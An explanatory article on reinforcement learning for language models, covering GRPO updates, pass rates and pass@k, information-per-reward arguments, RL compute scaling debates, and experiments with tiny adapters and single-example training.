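# Sample inefficiency and overfitting to evaluations in reinforcement learning for language models

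## How are language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its actions and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, the companies that build large language models have relied heavily on RL to improve their models at mathematics, programming and long tasks that require software tools. RL also has persistent critics, and most of their objections depend on details of the procedure.

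Training has two main stages. The first adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its model DeepSeek-V3. This stage produces a base model, which tends to continue a prompt as a web page might, instead of just answering it. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on the later parts of training, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and calendar trivia.

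In the second stage, the model attempts tasks and a program checks each result. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call one complete attempt, including the written reasoning, a rollout. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. In another, the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs the function and tests whether it returns 55 for the tenth. A correct result earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Because the reward depends only on the result, a rollout that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out earns as much as one with sound reasoning.

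Real training is more complicated than this. Companies usually fine-tune the model on example answers between the two stages. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes current RL as a mixture of automatic checks, written grading rubrics and tools, and treats the simplified version as useful mainly for teaching.

Before the recent enthusiasm for RL, ChatGPT already owed much of its style to RL from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, supplies the score. OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, changed opinion of RL. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which applied RL to the DeepSeek-V3 base model without worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The rest of the industry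 soon followed. RL was still a small part of training at that point, since Lambert estimates that all of R1's training after the base model took about 5% of the total compute. That share has since grown. Raschka (2025), in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, reports OpenAI staff as saying that o3 used ten times as much training compute as its predecessor, o1.

### One update, step by step

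DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It belongs to the policy-gradient family of methods, which raise the probability of actions in proportion to the score that followed them. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.)

An update starts with the model writing several rollouts for the same task. It picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts differ. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question; Shao and colleagues had used 64. The checker then grades every rollout, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one, a number for how much better it did than expected. "Expected" here just means the average of the group:

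$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of rollout *i*, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Finally the algorithm changes the parameters so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less so. The larger the advantage, the harder the push.

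Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success moves the model more than a common one. Some later variants don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

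GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit. A successful rollout of ten thousand tokens may contain one decisive idea, several wrong turns and a lot of filler, and GRPO makes all of it more likely. The method still works because, over many rollouts, helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the updates favoring them add up, while the updates to filler roughly cancel. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment, and GRPO mostly leaves this problem unsolved. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, addresses it more directly with a value function, a learned model that estimates, partway through a rollout, how well it will end. Shao and colleagues dropped the value function because it is typically a second model about as large as the first, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the score comes only at the end.

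Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The first stops a token from contributing to the update once training has moved its probability past a set ratio in the intended direction. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, though many recent training runs have removed it to leave more room for exploration.

### When a group carries no signal

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The rewards from such a group don't change the model's weights, although the rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others.

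How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*, the probability that a single rollout on a given task succeeds. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of *N* rollouts contains both successes and failures as 1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 50%, the chance is 99%. With a pass rate of 1%, it is about 8%, so more than nine in ten groups are wasted. Larger groups help but take more compute. At the 1% pass rate, 16 rollouts raise the chance to 15%, and 64 rollouts to 47%.

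Developers mostly respond by filtering tasks by difficulty. Lambert lists more than half a dozen projects that did this before large-scale RL, typically keeping tasks that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. At a pass rate of 20%, a group of 16 attempts has a 97% chance of being informative. The filter goes out of date as the model improves, so many projects filter again during the run. Filtering also removes the tasks that the model cannot yet do, which are presumably the ones its developers most want it to learn.

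### Environments and stale rollouts

A model can practise mathematics questions with only an answer key, but most other tasks need an environment, which is a set of tasks together with the tools, setting and grader needed to practise them. DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem came with a description of the bug, the faulty program, and a set of tests, at least some of which the program failed.

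*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more interactive case, in which a model works on hard mathematics problems and can run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model alternates between reasoning in words and running code. The sandbox returns the output or an error message, and variables persist from one call to the next. The checker scores the whole sequence only when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. One small model prepared for this setting averaged about 29 code calls and 37,000 tokens per problem. Each attempt still receives a single reward, and the algorithm treats the attempt just as it would treat an answer to a one-line sum.

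The theory behind policy gradients assumes on-policy learning, in which the rollouts come from the current version of the model, but hardly anyone does this exactly. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches for successive updates, so the last batch came from a model 15 updates out of date. Long rollouts add to the staleness. When answers run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens, waiting for the slowest one leaves chips idle, so many systems generate new rollouts while the model is still changing. Training can tolerate only a little staleness, which limits how far developers can reuse old rollouts. They can train on the same page of text more than once, but a rollout loses its value within a limited number of updates, and the model then has to generate a new one.

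### Pass rate and pass@k

The score developers usually publish, pass@1, is the pass rate averaged over the tasks in a test. One attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Guo and colleagues estimated pass@1 on AIME from 64 rollouts per problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. For a task with pass rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, a model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 90% on that problem.

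The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@256 of 50%. A model that solves every task one time in ten has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@256 is practically 100%. The first model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the second may be a better starting point for further RL, since it produces some successes to reinforce on every task.

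Plyusov and colleagues saw a milder version of this in training. Increasing GRPO's group size from two rollouts to eight raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME but lowered pass@256. They argue that a group of eight usually contains enough variety to trigger an update but often misses the rarer correct approaches, so the update strengthens the common approach at the expense of the rare ones. When pass@1 rises, the model may therefore be solving the same problems more reliably rather than solving more of them.

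### Four ways to count experience

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. Researchers measure experience in at least four different units, so the term means little unless the unit is specified.

The resources used in RL can be counted as distinct tasks, rollouts, tokens or computing, or human-made data. DeepSeek describes a pool of about 80,000 mathematics, code, science and logic questions for its RL. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Tokens and computing are closer to what a company pays for. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 hours of chip time, worth about 202,000 US dollars at the rental price that Guo and colleagues assume. The number of rollouts is a poor measure of this cost because R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. As for human-made data, R1-Zero needed questions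 and a way to check the answers, but no human-written solutions.

By the last measure R1-Zero looks very economical, and by the count of attempts it looks profligate. Both descriptions fit the same run. Techniques that save one kind of experience often spend another:

- Larger groups get more out of each hard task and use more rollouts to do it.
- Filtering by difficulty saves rollouts during the main run, but discards tasks, and developers must first spend rollouts (16 per task, say) to measure the pass rates.
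- Dropping the value function saves memory and computing on each update, while GRPO in turn needs many rollouts per task to form its average.
- Reusing a batch for several updates saves rollouts and makes them staler.

Training with fewer rollouts does not always have an obvious drawback. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups in which most rollouts succeed, and with eight rollouts per task they reached a pass@256 comparable to that of ordinary GRPO with 32.

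Figures for the data and computing used in RL can also leave out earlier training that the results depend on. Raschka describes a small model that improved markedly through RL on 7,000 examples with $42 worth of computing, enough to outscore an early version of o1 on AIME, though another team warned that gains of this kind are not always statistically significant. That model had already trained on the outputs of R1, so the $42 excludes much of the expense behind its performance. R1 also depended on earlier training. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before the five million rollouts of RL, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a great deal of mathematics and programming, which let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

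The case against current RL rests on three claims. The first is that RL learns little per unit of experience, and anyone who makes this claim needs to specify the unit. The second is that RL is brittle, so runs collapse or give different results for reasons largely unrelated to the idea being tested. The third is that RL's results are fitted to the evaluations, because models practise on tasks that resemble them in kind, format and grading, so the models' scores overstate what they can do elsewhere. Any of these claims can be false while the others hold. For example, a method might need millions of attempts and still produce a skill that carries over to new work, while a stable method that needs few attempts might improve only evaluation scores.

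## How much does a model learn from each reward?

Critics who call RL inefficient usually count experience in tokens, and the best-known version of their argument measures learning in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calculated the figures for this version in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

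Ord starts with pretraining, the next-token prediction that produces a base model. Identifying one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model that knows nothing can learn from a token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Late in training, it can predict most tokens fairly well from the surrounding text, and the figure falls to about 3. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage of about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, or 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, by its training data of about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. The match is closer than Ord expected, and he suspects that two inefficiencies happen to cancel, one in learning from the text and one in storing what was learned.

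RL with a right-or-wrong check yields at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning. That gives 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token of pretraining. Agents that use software tools get even less information per token. The evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 up to 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guesses that an attempt at a task at the edge of such a model's ability takes about a million output tokens. That would make the ratio three million to one, though Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The ratio grows as companies train on longer tasks. Ord cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who pointed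 out that a model training on month-long projects would get a single bit from each.

All of these figures are, as Ord says, upper limits on what a model could learn from the feedback, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A grader can also raise the limit by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does. The AI researcher Beren Millidge bases a reply to Ord on the idea that the few bits RL provides are highly relevant to the task.

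The figure for pretraining should also be lowered, because some of those 3 bits are unpredictability that no training could remove. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The right continuation depends on Bob, but pretraining still adjusts the model toward whichever color the writer happened to write. Late in training, such noise obscures much of what the model could learn.

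Nobody knows the true ratio, but Ord also makes a safer argument. For pretraining to fall below RL's ceiling on million-token rollouts, the model would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens of pretraining text. For GPT-4, that would mean about ten million bits in total, or little more than a megabyte, which is hard to believe of a model that can discuss both particle physics and Harry Potter. Pretraining almost certainly teaches a model more per token than RL does, by a wide but unknown margin. Ord also predicts that RL will make models narrower, but that depends on how skills carry over between tasks as well as on how much information the model receives.

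### The value of a pass or a fail

Even one bit per rollout is optimistic because, as Ord notes, a pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Patel builds a separate argument around this point. The information gained per unit of compute is the number of rollouts completed with that compute, multiplied by the bits gained from each rollout. Ord's argument is mostly about the number of rollouts, while Patel's is about the bits per rollout.

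In supervised learning, which includes pretraining, the model sees the right answer. If it had given that answer a probability *p*, it gains −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so an answer it thought unlikely teaches it more. In RL the model makes an attempt and finds out only whether the attempt passed. If *p* is the pass rate, the average information in the result is the binary entropy of *p*:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

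At a pass rate of 50%, both formulas give 1 bit. At 1%, seeing the right answer gives about 6.6 bits, while seeing a pass or a fail gives about 0.08 bits on average.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail | Chance that eight rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 92% |
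| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 99% |

Patel illustrates the difference with an untrained model that has to continue "The sky is". In supervised learning, the training data supplies the answer, "blue", and the update makes that word more likely. In RL, the model might guess "halcyon" and then "serendipity", and learn only that each is wrong. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 300,000 random guesses for a 95% chance of producing the right word at least once.

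The two formulas aren't quite comparable, because the first measures the surprise at one particular answer and the second is an average over outcomes. Above a pass rate of 50%, they make RL look more informative than supervised learning. That can't be right, since anyone who has seen the correct answer can work out whether a guess was correct. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these are accurate. Seeing the correct answer then gives 1.49 bits on average, while seeing whether a random guess from the model was right gives 0.91. Correcting the comparison makes RL look slightly worse than it does in Patel's version.

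Patel's use of a logarithmic scale is easier to dispute. He plots the two curves against the logarithm of the pass rate because each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of compute. On that scale, RL is competitive only in a short period at the end of training. But the scaling laws he has in mind describe a model's average surprise at the next token, and it's far from obvious that pass rates on mathematics problems follow the same rule. RL for language models also doesn't start from a random model. Developers usually select tasks with pass rates of 20% to 80%, where a rollout provides at least 0.72 bits. For those tasks, Patel's term reduces the information from its one-bit maximum by less than a third of a bit, which is trivial compared with the tens of thousands of tokens in the rollout.

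The term matters for tasks that the model almost never solves. Patel concludes that RL works best when something else keeps the pass rate in a useful range. Better pretraining, letting the model think for longer, and presenting tasks in order of difficulty all do this. Self-play, in which a program competes against a copy of itself, keeps the win rate near 50% automatically, and Patel thinks this is part of why it has worked so well in games. He also uses the formula to explain why RL so often seems to bring out abilities that the base model already had, since RL has almost no successes to learn from when the base model almost never succeeds at a task.

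### Noise, and one score for every token

At a pass rate of 1%, a reward provides 0.08 bits on average, but a failure provides only about 0.014 bits and a success 6.6. With eight rollouts per group, all eight fail 92% of the time, which makes the gradient, the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters, zero. Most of the remaining groups contain a single success with a very large advantage, so the update reflects the peculiarities of that one rollout, including any detours and lucky guesses. Averaging over many groups reduces this noise, but each additional group requires more rollouts.

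Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has complained that RL takes a single score from the end of a long attempt and spreads it over every token. GRPO does this, and Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that it usually needs fairly large batches to train stably. Identifying one decisive token among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, so even an ideal learner would need at least 14 results. GRPO is far from ideal because it can't choose the rollouts that would best identify the token. Instead, it relies on the effects of irrelevant tokens cancelling out over many rollouts.

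### Storing the result in very few numbers

If RL delivers so little information, a model should be able to store everything it learned from RL in a small number of parameters. Two groups have tested this, and one expected the result because of the bit-counting argument.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small adapter for each of its weight matrices, the grids of parameters used in most of its computing. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank sets how thin they are. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have about 3 million parameters in total. The company ran RL on two standard collections of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. It chose Llama because the rival Qwen models' pretraining had included data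 that improved their math, which would have made it hard to tell what RL had added.

Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, to within the noise of RL. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. At no more than one bit per rollout, the MATH run, with about 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts each, supplied at most 320,000 bits. The adapter could hold that much, since it had nearly ten times as many parameters, each able to store several bits. By the same calculation, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce its results. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training software, recommends smaller adapters for RL because each rollout yields roughly one bit.

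In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters. They kept the main directions of each weight matrix fixed, trained only a short list of numbers, and used fixed random matrices to turn those numbers into a change to the model. Different layers could share the same numbers, so the whole update could be as small as one parameter. With 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

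The gain on GSM8K may be under four points rather than fifteen. A second set of results in the same paper, with baselines from an earlier project, puts the untrained model at 88.2% and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. The averages over six tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. The untrained model scored 40.3%, the 13-parameter version 50.1%, a version with 196 parameters 53.2%, and full training 55.2%. Training thirteen parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. But every test was mathematics, and the Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that the model may already have contained the necessary knowledge, so that RL only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

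Morris and colleagues attribute the contrast with supervised fine-tuning to how each method separates signal from noise. A worked solution contains both useful reasoning and incidental choices of wording, with nothing to distinguish them, so the model has to store both. In RL, only the useful features of a rollout correlate with the reward, and the incidental ones cancel out over many rollouts.

The experiments support Ord's premise that RL puts little information into a model. They also undercut the idea that the low ceiling on information per rollout holds RL back, at least on tasks like these. The GSM8K training covered 7,500 problems three times with four rollouts each, which makes 90,000 rollouts and up to 90,000 bits. The 13-parameter update can hold 208 bits. If 208 bits are enough for most of the improvement, nearly all the information in the rewards was redundant. A richer reward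 might not have made the final model much better, though it might well have made training faster.

### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord uses charts that OpenAI published to examine how much a model improves with more training, which a count of bits can't measure. He compares RL compute with inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. Inference compute grows with the length of the model's reasoning.

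OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs of the model's score on AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes covering a factor of about 100, and relative values in a later version confirm this range. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement, or a factor of 10,000 where inference needs 100.

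The figure depends on how one extends the line. If a straight line runs through 33% and 66%, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times the compute. Ord thinks the points lie on the middle of an S-shaped curve, and a standard curve of that shape gives slightly over 10,000 times. His number is a reasonable reading of the chart, but it comes from extending a short line by a factor of about 100 in compute.

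Ord checked the rule against several results. In a chart from the launch of o3, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute (three for o1 and one more for o3), which is close to what the rule predicts. The rule also implies that ten times as much RL should be worth about three times as much inference, and o3 did match o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. This would fit the rule if OpenAI had again used ten times as much RL, but that is an assumption, so this check is weak.

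The comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that an equivalent gain would take around 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, which implies a million times as much RL compute. Ord argues that companies could accept RL's poor returns because they started from almost no RL. If a tenfold increase in RL raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, it added only about 9% to the total. A chart from xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4 model, in July 2025, had already used about as much compute as pretraining. At that level, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten. In the first version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from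 October 2025, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability before RL could no longer be scaled up with little extra compute. A month later he allowed for "another jump or two".

### Does low information make the slope shallow?

Ord wrote that such poor returns fit with RL's low information per token. A reader objected that the connection fails mathematically. Suppose a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in compute *C*:

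$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If RL gets 10,000 times less out of each unit of compute, *C* becomes *C*/10,000, and the score becomes

$$S = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C$$

The line drops by 4*b*, and its slope stays the same. A constant inefficiency, however large, increases the compute RL needs from the start but doesn't change how much the next tenfold increase improves performance. Inefficiency could explain a shallower slope only if it grew as training went on.

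Learning might slow down during training for several reasons. Rewards become less informative as a model approaches 100% accuracy, although harder tasks can offset this. The model may also overfit to a limited set of training tasks, so more and more of what it learns is irrelevant to the test. Finally, rollouts get longer, so the same compute produces fewer rewards.

Ord accepted that low information was the wrong kind of explanation for the whole effect, and took up the point about answer length. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps will then rise half as steeply when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

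That accounts for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same improvement. The reader who raised the objection guessed one and a half to two times as many, and expected the difference to shrink as companies bought more training tasks as well as more compute. The disagreement matters a great deal for cost. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million-fold increase in RL by Ord's estimate, but a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase by the reader's.

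Replying to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the AI-trends research group Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, extra inference often seems a better use of compute than extra RL. But it considers the evidence on RL thin, because the slopes are estimated from a few data points and outsiders don't know the details of the training runs. Epoch AI also notes that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of its costs, so its early charts may understate what RL can do.

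Epoch AI also questions whether long reasoning will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took around 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Even with the higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. It acknowledges that part of that fall may come from small models that imitate larger ones and do better on benchmarks than in use. This is a good answer to Ord's worry that users will keep paying heavily for long reasoning. It isn't evidence about the slope of RL, since cheaper chips and shorter answers would lower the cost of a given ability even if RL had stopped improving models.

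### Curves with a ceiling

The comparison that Epoch used comes from the largest published study of RL scaling, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each training recipe they fitted the pass rate *R* to a curve that levels off:

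$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start of a run, *A* is the pass rate it would approach with unlimited compute, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. One fit for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, gave a *B* of about 2. At that value, a run needs nine times as much compute to reach 90% of its total gain as to reach 10%. By ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, about 1% of the gain is left.

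Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, continued the run to 100,000, and found that the new results were close to the extrapolated curve. They used 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so they were measuring progress on familiar kinds of problem, but scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily.

Recipes differed in both their speed and their ceiling, the performance at which they levelled off, and a method that led early could end up behind. Replacing the rule that turns advantages into updates raised the ceiling considerably. So did longer rollouts and larger batches, though both slowed progress at first. A much larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. It also helped to leave out groups whose rollouts all scored the same, and to permanently drop a problem once the model solved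 it at least 90% of the time, because each further rollout then provides less than half a bit of information. Both of these changes follow directly from the arithmetic of pass rates.

Each of these curves describes one model, one recipe and one set of problems. OpenAI very likely changed all three between o1 and o3, so Ord's line probably joins points from several curves. If a company only ran the same recipe for longer, it would do worse than Ord's straight line because the run would level off. It could do better than the line if it kept improving its recipe and problem set.

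Companies have since reported gains over long RL training runs without an obvious ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the RL system behind its model MAI-Thinking-1 as built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", and Meta reported the same kind of gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which is the pattern of diminishing returns that Ord described. The reports are evidence against an early ceiling, but they don't show that further gains now take little compute.

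Short runs can't settle whether there is a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and a leveling curve, on a logarithmic axis, to the first 200 steps of two runs. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then trained to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and programming leveled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Because the test less than doubled the compute, it gives only modest support for claims about 10,000-fold increases.

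The choice of score also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents on two computer games instead of language tasks. The average game score was too uneven to extrapolate. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, worked better. They computed it by comparing every pair of agents on the same set of games and counting which scored higher. The rating rose log-linearly with compute, and the trend held when they increased compute by up to 100 times. However, the best model size in one game did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

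*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the most direct challenge to a single exchange rate between RL and other compute. The researchers pretrained small language models on records of human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, which let them vary both stages without much compute. The slope of the RL curve rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so a model with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same tendency. This evidence suggests that Ord's slope is specific to OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 and would change with a better base model.

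Shen and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For pass@1 in a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share in the best-performing mixes rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, which suggests that RL does not always give worse returns than pretraining. For pass@16 in the larger models, additional RL did little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

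## Why does RL bring fast gains if each reward carries so little?

RL can improve a model a great deal within tens of updates, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of one bit per rollout. Beren Millidge, who had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, wrote in July 2026 that a few hundred or a few thousand steps of RL often take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance, and that large gains can appear after only ten. Ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. At R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, ten steps of RL supply at most 5,120 bits. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining would supply as much from about 1,700 tokens, or a few pages of text.

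Millidge argues that RL brings fast gains because the few bits in a reward all concern success, while pretraining mixes the useful information with a much larger amount about wording, names and layout. He describes this as a difference in signal-to-noise ratio and compares it to lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, late in pretraining. Smaller updates average out more of the noise, and the model improves abruptly over the next few hundred or thousand steps. He argues that RL has a similar effect on one narrow kind of task.

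The fast gains also depend on the base model. If pretraining has already taught it most of what a task requires, the rewards only have to change it slightly. By contrast, programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen, and they needed far more play than a person does.

Millidge presents all this as speculation. If it is right, RL should need to change very little in the model, as the 13-parameter experiment suggests, and RL should fail when the base model almost never succeeds.

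Part of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts usually works less well than RL, even though every token then provides a signal, and he attributes this to the incidental tokens. But Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the average update from freshly sampled successes points exactly in the direction that raises the logarithm of the pass rate. Given enough rollouts, incidental wording therefore cancels out in this kind of fine-tuning too. It probably does worse than RL for some other reason, such as random error in small samples or the use of successes from an earlier version of the model.

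The same researchers tested RL at very low pass rates by training an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The reward was 1 for naming the right category, which a random guess does about 0.1% of the time. Even with 1,024 guesses per image, standard RL made no meaningful progress, as Millidge predicts, while ordinary supervised training improved steadily. However, a variant of RL that learned from equally sparse successes came close to supervised training once it had enough guesses per image. It divided each update by the number of successes instead of the number of guesses, so rare successes counted for much more. The rewards therefore contained enough information to learn from, but standard RL gave it too little weight.

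### One training problem

If the base model is already close to the desired behavior, a handful of tasks might be enough to get it there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave nearly the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

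The problem didn't have to be hard. One that worked about as well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right except the last, which was taking a cube root. The answer key gave 12.8, although 12.7 is closer.

This training used only one distinct task, the fewest possible, but an ordinary number of rollouts. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem, so training on the sail problem took about 1.9 million rollouts to reach its best score at step 1,860. The model was solving the problem nearly every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising long afterward. By step 1,860, its reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions stayed readable.

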